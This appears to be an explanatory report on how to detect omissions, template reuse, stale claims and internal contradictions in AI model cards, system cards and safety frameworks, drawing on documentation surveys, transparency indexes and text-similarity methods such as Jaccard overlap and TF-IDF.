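# Detecting template reuse and internal inconsistency in AI safety documentation

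## What do model cards, system cards and safety frameworks say, and how can they go wrong?

Developers usually publish documentation when they release an AI model. A model card states the model's origin, intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report that leading developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish at a release, covering safety tests and safeguards for the model as deployed. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards, and what it will then do.

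Developers write all of these documents about their own products. Customers, regulators and outside researchers mostly cannot inspect the training data or rerun the internal tests, so they depend on the developer's claims. A claim here is a single statement in a document that someone could check and find true or false.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). The group, mostly at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so people often date the idea to that year. They were reacting to failures discovered only after deployment, such as commercial face recognition that made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Their model card was a record of one or two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics,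 evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They intended it for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and the people affected by a model's decisions.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends above all that test results be split by group, because an average can hide a failure. One of its two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

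The other sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the various groups more evenly. A version 5 card that reused the version 1 results would therefore have misdescribed the model. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card at every release. They also wrote that a card's accuracy relies on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, "whether intended or unintended".

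Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, helped make model cards routine. Its *Model Card Guidebook* (2022) came with a template, an annotated version with instructions for filling it in, and a tool for people who don't program. The site held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025 (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, *Blueprints of Trust*, 2025), so the typical author of a model card is now probably a small team or one person filling in a template. Many cards have gaps, and the 100 surveyed for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covered safety much less thoroughly than technical matters.

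### System cards

A model is only part of what a customer uses. A chat product also includes standing instructions, filters, connected tools and monitoring, any of which can change how safe the product is. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat credit Meta with formalizing the idea of documenting the whole system. Meta has published 22 system cards on matters such as how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Companies have no common format for this documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic call their release reports system cards, Microsoft publishes similar material as "transparency notes", and Google relies on model cards plus separate safety documents.

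The release reports have grown quickly. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight of them, beginning with OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which mostly gave examples of risks and described what OpenAI had done about them. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o added a rating for each area of risk. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 passed 300 and covers two products with the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. A test result for one may not apply to the other, so a chart that names the wrong product can be misleading even when its numbers are correct.

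Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed less than three months later. A team that has to write documents that long that quickly has good reason to start from its previous card.

Some developers split their safety documentation across several files. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a short model card, a report on how the model fared under Google's safety framework, and a supplement on methods. As Samadi points out, someone who reads only the card gets the conclusion without most of the reasoning. Separate documents can also contradict each other even if each looks fine when read alone.

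### Safety frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. According to the copy of their pledge in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could reduce its risks enough.

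Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds (levels of ability at which new safeguards become necessary) and only eight give conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most such risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of it a legal duty.

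### How the documents depend on each other

A company sets a rule in its safety framework, its testers produce a result, and the company reports the result and its decision in the model or system card. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows this sequence unusually clearly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated in *Path to Astra* (2026). The first is that the model can, with no human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

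OpenAI's testers ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, and it scored 100%. They worried that the test material might have been in its training data, a problem called contamination, so they built a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while it built and tested them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, reports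 the rating, the safeguards and the release.

Each step, and each connection between steps, could be wrong. The score might be wrong or might not justify the rating, and the safeguards in the card might fall short of what the framework requires. A correct score might also belong to a different version of the model. OpenAI noted, for example, that the published cyber results came from Astra with a special level of access for security work, "not the default production configuration". Without that note, readers would have assumed the scores applied to the product that most customers use.

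Samadi judges release documents by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from test to threshold to decision. By that measure, even the good ones are incomplete. OpenAI does not publish most of its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, which presumably contain much of that reasoning.

### Four faults

The card below is invented, as are the company, Larkspur, and its chatbot, Larkspur 2. The chatbot works well in thirty languages. A week before its release, engineers switched off the filter on its replies because the filter was slow, and nobody told the person writing the card.

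| Heading | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Model | Larkspur 2, released March 2026 |
| Input | Text only |
| Intended use | Answering customers' questions, including questions about photographs they upload |
| Training data | |
| Limitations | Larkspur 1 performs poorly in languages other than English. |
| Safeguards | A filter screens every reply before the customer sees it. |

The blank entry for training data is an omission, which is missing information that the document's own format or a rule calls for. The writer pasted the line on limitations from the card for Larkspur 1. This is template reuse, which is text carried over from a form, a tool or another model's document without being adapted to the system described. The entries for input and intended use contradict each other, because a chatbot that accepts only text cannot answer questions about photographs. An internal contradiction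 is a pair of claims in one document, or in one release's set of documents, that cannot both be true. The line on safeguards is a mismatch with the system, which is a claim that is false of the released model or product, even if the document is consistent.

Some of these faults are harder to find than others. Anyone who reads the card closely can see the omission and the contradiction. The reuse is visible only because the writer left the old name in. If the writer had changed "Larkspur 1" to "Larkspur 2", nothing would show that the sentence was copied, and it would also have become a mismatch, since the new model handles other languages well. To discover the missing filter, someone would have to test the product or talk to the engineers.

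### Shared format and copied content

"Template" can mean a set of headings or the text under them, and only the text can be false. Shared headings are a large part of what makes model cards useful. Mitchell and colleagues wanted people to be able to compare models before choosing one, which is hard if every developer reports different things in a different order. Two cards with the same headings or the same description of a standard test may both be accurate.

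Copying content is risky because the system it describes may have changed, but it is not always a fault. For example, Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards. This is reasonable, and Anthropic states it openly, but it means that one company's mistake can be repeated in another company's card.

Boilerplate is wording so general that it would fit many systems equally well. For example, OpenAI wrote that it trained Astra, like its other models, on diverse datasets that it filtered through its data processing pipeline. There is no reason to think this is untrue, but readers learn almost nothing about Astra from it.

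Careful organizations also leave old text in new editions. METR's December 2025 survey covers twelve frameworks, but its summary still refers to "all three policies", apparently left over from the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The error is minor and won't mislead anyone who reads the next page.

### Error, staleness and deception

False claims can arise in several ways. An error is a claim that was never true because the writer made a mistake. A stale claim was true when written, but the system has since changed. Deception requires a writer who knows a statement is false or misleading and wants readers to believe it.

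The corrections listed in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card include examples of the innocent kinds of error. Sixteen days after publication, Anthropic changed the executive summary's description of alignment risk, the risk from the model's own misbehavior, from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Any attentive reader could have caught this internal contradiction. The original wording made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was, so it was probably not an attempt to mislead.

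Anthropic also corrected its account of a test named BenchCAD. The card had described a grading change that was not yet in place for the runs that produced the published scores. Only someone with records of the runs could have known this. OpenAI made a similar correction to Astra's card, revising its scores on a set of health tests after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly.

Anthropic lists the BenchCAD correction under section 8.15.4, but in the card's table of contents BenchCAD is section 8.16.4, and 8.15.4 covers methods for multi-agent tests. Someone may have mistyped the number (an error), or the sections may have moved after someone wrote it (staleness). The card alone is not enough to tell which happened, and the answer matters little.

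A clearer case of staleness came two days after the release. Anthropic had changed how Fable 5 handles requests for help with building frontier language models, and it rewrote the passages that described the earlier safeguard. Copies saved on the first day describe a version of the product that Anthropic no longer offers.

A reader with only the text can often show that something is wrong and, with dates and a list of changes, can sometimes show that a claim has gone out of date. Deception is much harder to show because it depends on what the writer knew. A false sentence reads the same whether its author was careless or lying, so telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as test logs or internal messages. These mistakes are public because Anthropic and OpenAI listed them, and a company that never published a correction would seem to have made fewer mistakes.

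Two cards can appear to contradict each other when both are right, because they give scores for different versions of a model under the same name. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores it published at launch.

Any method of checking documents therefore needs two measures. Recall is the share of real faults that a check finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that looked only for blank entries would raise one warning about the Larkspur card. That warning would be correct, so precision would be 100%, but the program would find only one of the card's four faults, so recall would be 25%. A program that flagged every score that changed from one OpenAI card to the next could easily have low precision instead, flagging a few real mistakes among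 many differences that OpenAI has already explained.

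## How complete is AI documentation, and how much of it is template text?

Omissions and template text are the easiest faults to count, because a researcher can look for them without running the model. Since 2022, four groups have surveyed model cards on Hugging Face for these faults, and two other projects score what leading companies disclose and do about safety. Nearly every popular model now has a card, but many cards have included little about limitations or testing, and software writes much of the text. None of these projects set out to check whether the documents' claims are true.

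### Empty headings in 2022

The two oldest surveys describe Hugging Face in 2022, when it held fewer than 75,000 models. By mid-2025 it held more than twenty times as many, so the surveys' percentages are out of date. They are still useful, partly because one of the surveys relied on people rather than a program to read the cards.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) is based on every card on the site on July 4, 2022. Of 55,280 models, only 21,902 (39.6%) had a card with anything in it. Two of the researchers took a random sample of 378 of these cards and sorted their sections under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. For each heading, they recorded whether the section was missing, empty, filled with text that didn't fit its title, or filled with the right kind of text. They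 agreed well (79% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement) and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

On average, 8.79% of sections were empty, 2.3% had content that didn't match the title, and 17.38% had content that did. These figures add up to only about 28%, apparently because the averages include sections that a card lacked altogether. Of the sections present, roughly 31% were empty and 8% had content that didn't match the title.

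The averages also hide large differences between headings:

| Heading | Cards with the heading | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | 93.7% | Content didn't match the title in 21.6% of cards |
| Training data | 57.7% | Empty in 30.2% of cards |
| Intended use | 52.4% | Empty in 31% of cards |
| Metrics | 6.9% | Usually missing |
| Ethical considerations | 0.3% | Almost always missing |
| Caveats and recommendations | 0.3% | Almost always missing |

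More than half of the "intended use" headings therefore had nothing under them. A template or a tool probably supplied most of these empty headings, since few people write a heading and leave it blank. The 0.3% for ethical considerations is one card out of 378.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also read 321 dataset cards. Because Hugging Face enforced a standard format for these, every card had all the main sections, but 10 of the 19 subsections were each empty in at least 57% of the cards.

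In this report, a mismatch with the system means that the documentation describes the system incorrectly. Text under the wrong section title can still be accurate, such as a correct description of the training data that appears under "model details". The survey measured whether text was present and in the right place, and nobody ran the 378 models to check whether it was true.

### Sections written by software

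*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered more cards in less detail, using the site as it was three months later, on October 1, 2022. A program sorted the sections of all 32,111 cards by keywords, so that a mention of CO2, for example, marked a section as being about environmental impact. It classified about 90% of the sections.

Of the cards studied, 74.3% had a training section, 17.4% a limitations section, 15.4% an evaluation section and 2.0% an environmental section. After adjusting for model type, training sections were becoming more common, while the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week.

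Liang and colleagues give the share of models with a card as 44.2% in their text and 42.8% in a figure caption. They found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, which is 42.8%, so the caption is right. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people who downloaded a model usually got one with some documentation.

The clearest measurement of template text comes from the environmental sections of model cards. Only 639 of 32,111 cards had such a section, and tools that build a model and write part of its card produced 542 of them (84.8%). Of these 542 sections, 374 named AutoNLP and 168 named AutoTrain, and the wording matched the tools' template exactly. Without the tools, only 97 cards would have had an environmental section.

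This is template text, but it isn't clearly template reuse, because the tools reported the emissions from training the particular model. A figure that software logs during training is probably more reliable than one a developer reconstructs later. Liang and colleagues also welcomed the practice for making developers more aware of emissions. The high share mostly shows that a section can be present because of the tool a developer used, and it is weak evidence of how much care the developer took.

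Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were longer, averaging 521 words against 191 for all cards, and 39% of them had a limitations section. But some of the extra text was boilerplate. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections in this top group and in 11.6% of those across the site. The evaluation sections tended to give one overall score per test, although the original model card paper's main recommendation was to split results by group.

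### Do fuller cards change what people download?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A coauthor employed by Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. They uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. They then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

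The comparison is a "difference in differences":

effect = (change in downloads for models given a card) − (change in downloads for the control models)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general rise in traffic to the site.

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. In the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the control group. The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks after both uploads, and should have affected the control group too. The batch that showed an effect had only 16 models, so the experiment is weak evidence that better cards attract users.

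It measured only downloads, so it gives no evidence about accuracy. Someone who probably had not trained most of these models could write a card that looked complete for each in well under an hour. A survey of completeness would count all 42 as large improvements, whether or not the new text was accurate.

### What happens to a card when someone adapts the model

Many developers on Hugging Face start from an existing model and modify it, and each change can make the original model card wrong for the new model. They may fine-tune the original (train it further on narrower data), quantize it (store its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or merge it with another model.

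Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They used the tags in which developers name the model they started from to draw family trees and compare each "parent" model with its "children". By the time of the study, 67% of models had a card, up from about 43% in October 2022. The median card had 238 words and the average was 436. The median is the better measure of typical length because very long cards raise the average, and the longest had about 2.8 million words.

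A parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases on fine-tuned models and adapters but not on merged or quantized ones, which suggests that the phrases come from particular fine-tuning software packages.

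The 30% figure could overstate or understate the amount of template text. The search for two phrases misses cards made with tools that don't add a notice, and cards whose authors deleted it. It also counts cards whose authors kept the notice but rewrote everything under it. Measuring how much of a card is copied requires comparing it with other cards.

Licenses also changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues compared. Most of the changes were from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. For example, the license for Google's Gemma models bans certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When a Gemma derivative's license changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are open-source licenses without those conditions.

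Some of these changes may breach the parent model's license, but others may be allowed, since many licenses let people release modified versions under new terms. Laufer and colleagues think developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness would also explain part of the pattern, because an uploader has to enter something and Apache 2.0 is a familiar choice. Whatever the reason, the comparison is useful because it requires only the public records of both models and identifies specific claims that somebody should explain.

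### Safety wording in the most popular models

The newest of the four surveys, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers only the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on, and an open-weight one is a model whose weights anyone can download. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card. The cards included an explicit license for 425 models and safety-specific fields for 376, but an acceptable-use policy for only 106.

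The group then searched the cards for words associated with twelve kinds of risk listed by the US standards agency NIST. The number of safety words depended much more on who made the model than on how popular it was. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to have few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding that popular models have fuller cards, because all 500 of these models are popular.

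Chae and colleagues used a program to place cards with similar text near each other, and several large developers' cards formed separate clusters. This is probably because those developers reuse their own templates, but a company's models also resemble each other, so accurate descriptions of them would be similar.

The keyword search probably has low precision and imperfect recall as a check for safety information. The search terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's translation capabilities would count. The reported total of 256 models in this category is probably much too high. Similarly, instructions for setting up a Python environment would count as a mention of environmental impact. The list has no entry for "jailbreak", "refusal" or "toxic", so the search could miss a card that reported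 a relevant test.

The group's other main criticism is that safety sections often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without details of what anyone tested, which failures they saw, or what kind of attack made the model less safe. Chae and colleagues don't report how many cards do this. The warning is a good example of boilerplate because it doesn't help anyone choose between two language models.

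One proposed remedy is a separate safety card that records observed behavior under specific kinds of misuse, along with the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or a model judged the answers. A sample entry, "Refuses 95% of direct requests", has an advantage over a general warning because someone could show it to be false. Developers of derived models would also rerun the safety tests after significant changes, and would refer to the original model's safety card instead of copying it word for word.

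Reading cards alone can also give a misleading picture of what a company has published. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the cards nor the licenses refer to it. Most of these models carry the Apache 2.0 license, which grants broad rights for any purpose, while the policy restricts certain uses. A user who finds both documents can't easily tell which one governs. By omitting the policy, the cards also hide a possible contradiction between it and the license.

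### How much do leading companies disclose?

Hugging Face cards contain little information about companies that keep their strongest models private. Two recurring projects cover those companies. Each uses both public documents and answers from the companies.

The first is a yearly index of transparency run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labor; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 concern how people use it. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on six more from public information, using an AI agent to look for documents they had missed and checking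 its findings by hand.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36. Within that group, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 despite publishing model weights.

Most importantly for safety documentation, companies usually publish the results of capability and risk tests but often leave out the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out contamination. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators for basic model information,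 such as size and architecture.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the index changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that this was the first edition to revise the original indicators, and the researchers deliberately made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which averaged about 22. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 averaged about 49 in 2025.

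Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, although Writer and IBM improved considerably. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Submitting a report can raise a company's score, because the company can use it to disclose information it had never published before. In 2024, companies did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each.

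The scores are also aging. The models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

The second project, the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), is more recent and looks at safety practices as well as disclosure. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from system cards, policies, research papers, news reports, outside test results and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The Institute averaged the grades, but each expert decided how much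 weight to give the 37 indicators.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (of 4.3) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
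| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D- |

Grades fell for four of the eight companies that had an earlier grade and rose only for Meta. The experts graded the three leaders higher on information sharing than overall. As with the transparency index, the new grades are not fully comparable with the earlier ones, because the Institute added two indicators on harmful incidents and military use and one new expert joined the panel.

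Some of the indicators have little to do with either safety or documentation. One records whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could disagree with that statement and still document its models accurately.

The Institute's own report contains inconsistencies and repeated text. Its table gives OpenAI a C, but the text under "Results" gives it a C+. The table is probably right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The Institute appears to round down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B-. The C+ in the text may be left over from the previous edition, which gave OpenAI that grade. The report also refers to "eight companies", the number graded in the previous edition, before listing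 nine. Its recommendations for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are identical. That may be fair, as none of the three has published a safety framework, but none of them gets specific advice.

### Complete but false, short but accurate

A completeness score measures how many questions a document answers, but not whether the answers are right. The invented card for Larkspur 2 in the previous section has five of its six entries filled in, so it is 83% complete. If the writer fills the blank by stating that Larkspur trained the model on "diverse, high-quality data", the card becomes 100% complete, but readers learn almost nothing. The copied limitation, the contradiction about photographs and the missing filter remain, and a search for blanks would no longer find anything wrong with the card.

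The same problem affects the indexes of leading companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Indicators in the transparency index generally measure whether a company disclosed something. For example, part of the improvement in 2024 came from companies stating that they used no human labor to create training data, which may well be true but would be very hard for an outsider to check. IBM's score of 95 shows that it answered nearly all of the index's questions, which is valuable, but it doesn't show how many of the answers are correct.

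Low scores can also mislead. The card for a quantized model might have only two sentences, which name the original model, link to its card and state the new precision. Nearly every survey above would rate this card as poor, even though both sentences could be true. A longer card that repeated the original's test scores could be worse, because quantization can change the results. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models list fewer languages than their parents. If a developer fine-tuned and tested a model only in English, listing only English makes the card shorter and more accurate.

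The Institute points out that when a company discloses little, outsiders struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that doesn't report a test may have run a good one and kept it private, or may never have run one. An omission is therefore a reason to ask the company which is true.

To measure accuracy, researchers would need to check a random sample of claims from many cards against the model, the training records or the product, and report the share that are false. They could also test whether more complete cards contain fewer false claims. They plausibly do, since a developer who is careful with one part of a card is probably careful with the rest. But tools and templates can fill in a section without any care from the developer, and none of the surveys discussed here tested the connection.

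## How can copied text be measured, and when does copying matter?

To find copied text, a checker has to compare a card with something else, such as the blank template, the card for the developer's previous model or other companies' cards. Counting sections won't find it, because a paragraph pasted from last year's card fills a section just as well as a new one does. Different ways of comparing text can give very different results for the same pair of sentences. Whether the copying matters depends on the system as well as the text.

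### Removing the template

The sensible first step is to remove the template's text, such as headings, instructions and standard sentences. Otherwise, two nearly empty cards will look like copies of each other. If each has 200 words of template and 20 words written by its developers, about 90% of the text will match even if the developers wrote completely different things.

McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, describe a Hugging Face template for documenting datasets that has the words "More Information Needed" in each section. They chose this placeholder to encourage people to fill the section in later, but it also makes unfilled sections easy to find with a simple search. Plausible sample text would be worse, because it looks like an answer if nobody replaces it.

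Removing the template works only if the checker has the right version of it, and an author who changes a word or two of the standard text can defeat an exact match. Removing the template also doesn't reveal text copied from another model's card, so the checker has to compare cards to find it.

### Edits and shared phrases

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. When edits are counted in whole words, "The model may produce biased or harmful text" is one substitution away from "The model may produce biased or offensive text". Edit distance suits comparisons between two editions of one document, and software that highlights changes between versions of a file works in much the same way. But edit distance handles moved text badly. If a developer moves a section unchanged from the front of a card to the back, every word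 in it counts as both a deletion and an insertion.

Comparing short word sequences avoids most of that problem. A program lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each text, then calculates the Jaccard similarity:

overlap = (sequences in both texts) ÷ (different sequences in either text)

Each of the two sentences above has six three-word sequences. They share four: "The model may", "model may produce", "may produce biased" and "produce biased or". The first sentence also has "biased or harmful" and "or harmful text", and the second has "biased or offensive" and "or offensive text". That makes eight different sequences, so the overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. Changing one word in eight halved the score because each word belongs to up to three sequences.

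The table compares the first sentence with three others.

| Compared with "The model may produce biased or harmful text" | Word edits | Three-word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may produce biased or offensive text | 1 | 0.5 | Nearly the same |
| The model will not produce biased or harmful text | 2 | 0.3 | Opposite |
| Some answers could be prejudiced or hurtful | 7 | 0 | Roughly the same |

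Both measures score the opposite claim as more similar to the original than the paraphrase is. This is fine for detecting copying, since someone probably wrote the opposite claim by editing the original. But both measures will miss a borrowed paragraph that someone has rewritten in their own words.

Jaccard similarity can also understate copying when two documents differ greatly in length. Suppose a short model card has 500 different sequences, all of which reappear in a system card with 5,000. The Jaccard similarity is only 500/5,000 = 0.1, although the developer copied the whole short card. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter document gives 1.0, which is more useful here. Because system cards now run to hundreds of pages, comparing them section by section would usually work better than calculating one score for the whole document.

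### Rare words and similar meanings

A shared phrase is better evidence of copying when it is rare. Thousands of cards contain "the model was trained on", so two cards that share it may be otherwise unrelated. A misspelling or an odd turn of phrase that appears in only two cards is much stronger evidence.

A standard way to allow for this is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its simplest form, the weight of a word in a document is:

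weight = (times the word appears in the document) × log(documents in the collection ÷ documents containing the word)

In a collection of 1,000 cards, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of zero, because log(1) = 0. A word that appears in 10 gets log(100), or 2 in base 10, for each use. The program treats each document as a list of these weights and compares two lists by their cosine similarity. It multiplies the two weights for each word, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score runs from 0, for documents with no weighted words in common, to 1, for documents that use them in identical proportions.

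TF-IDF on single words ignores their order, so "Larkspur beat its rival" and "Its rival beat Larkspur" get a perfect similarity score. It also misses paraphrases that use different words. It is designed to give less weight to common wording, which includes boilerplate. To find boilerplate, a checker has to look for common phrases instead of rare ones.

Sentence embeddings are the main way to catch paraphrase. A language model trained to give similar lists of numbers to sentences with similar meanings turns each sentence into such a list, and the program compares the lists, again usually by cosine similarity. "Some answers could be prejudiced or hurtful" would probably score as similar to the original warning. But two developers who independently describe the same problem will also write sentences that score as similar, so a high score is weaker evidence of copying than a long run of identical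 words. Embeddings can also be insensitive to small changes that matter a great deal in a safety document, such as an added "not" or the difference between refusing 95% and 59% of harmful requests.

A reasonable approach is to match exact phrases to find pasted text, use embeddings to suggest passages that may be reworded, and have a person read both sets.

### Lessons from company filings

Accounting researchers have used methods like these on a much larger scale, because public companies must publish long annual reports and investors have complained for years that these are full of boilerplate. Their results concern finance rather than AI safety, but they help distinguish kinds of similarity that a single score would combine.

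Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, studied annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the US from 1998 to 2011. They looked for four-word phrases that were extremely common among reports from the same country, leaving out phrases that the law probably required. A report's boilerplate score was the percentage of its words in sentences with at least one of these phrases. They chose phrases partly because earlier research, also used to detect plagiarism, explains why different writers are very unlikely to use the same wording even when they discuss the same subject.

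This rule classifies a whole sentence as boilerplate if it contains one common phrase, even when the sentence includes a useful figure. Lang and Stice-Lawrence therefore repeated the analysis without counting boilerplate sentences that contained informative numbers, and reached the same conclusions.

They also measured how similar each company's report was to those of its peers, the 30 companies closest in size in the same industry and year. They calculated the cosine similarity between the words in the company's report and those in each peer's report, and used the median. Companies with less boilerplate tended to have shares that were easier to trade, more analysts following them and more institutional investors. So did companies whose reports were more similar to those of American peers.

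Boilerplate went with worse outcomes and similarity with better ones. These findings are compatible because a bank that reports its bad loans in the same terms as other banks will resemble them but still report its own figures. When countries made companies adopt a shared set of international accounting rules, boilerplate fell and similarity to peers rose. Lang and Stice-Lawrence quote the US accounting standards board's statement that "like things must look alike and different things must look different", which would also be a good rule for model cards.

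*Textual analysis and international financial reporting* makes cautious claims about cause and effect, and Chen and Li (2015) consider other explanations for its findings in *Discussion of "Textual analysis and international financial reporting"*. Companies that attract more analysts may come under more pressure to write better reports.

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures specificity, the opposite of boilerplate, in the section of American annual reports where companies list their main risks. A program counted the names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. For example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores about 0.22 because two of its nine words are such names, while "One of our geographic segments relies heavily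 on one supplier" scores zero. Accounting students rated a random sample by hand, and their ratings largely matched the program's scores.

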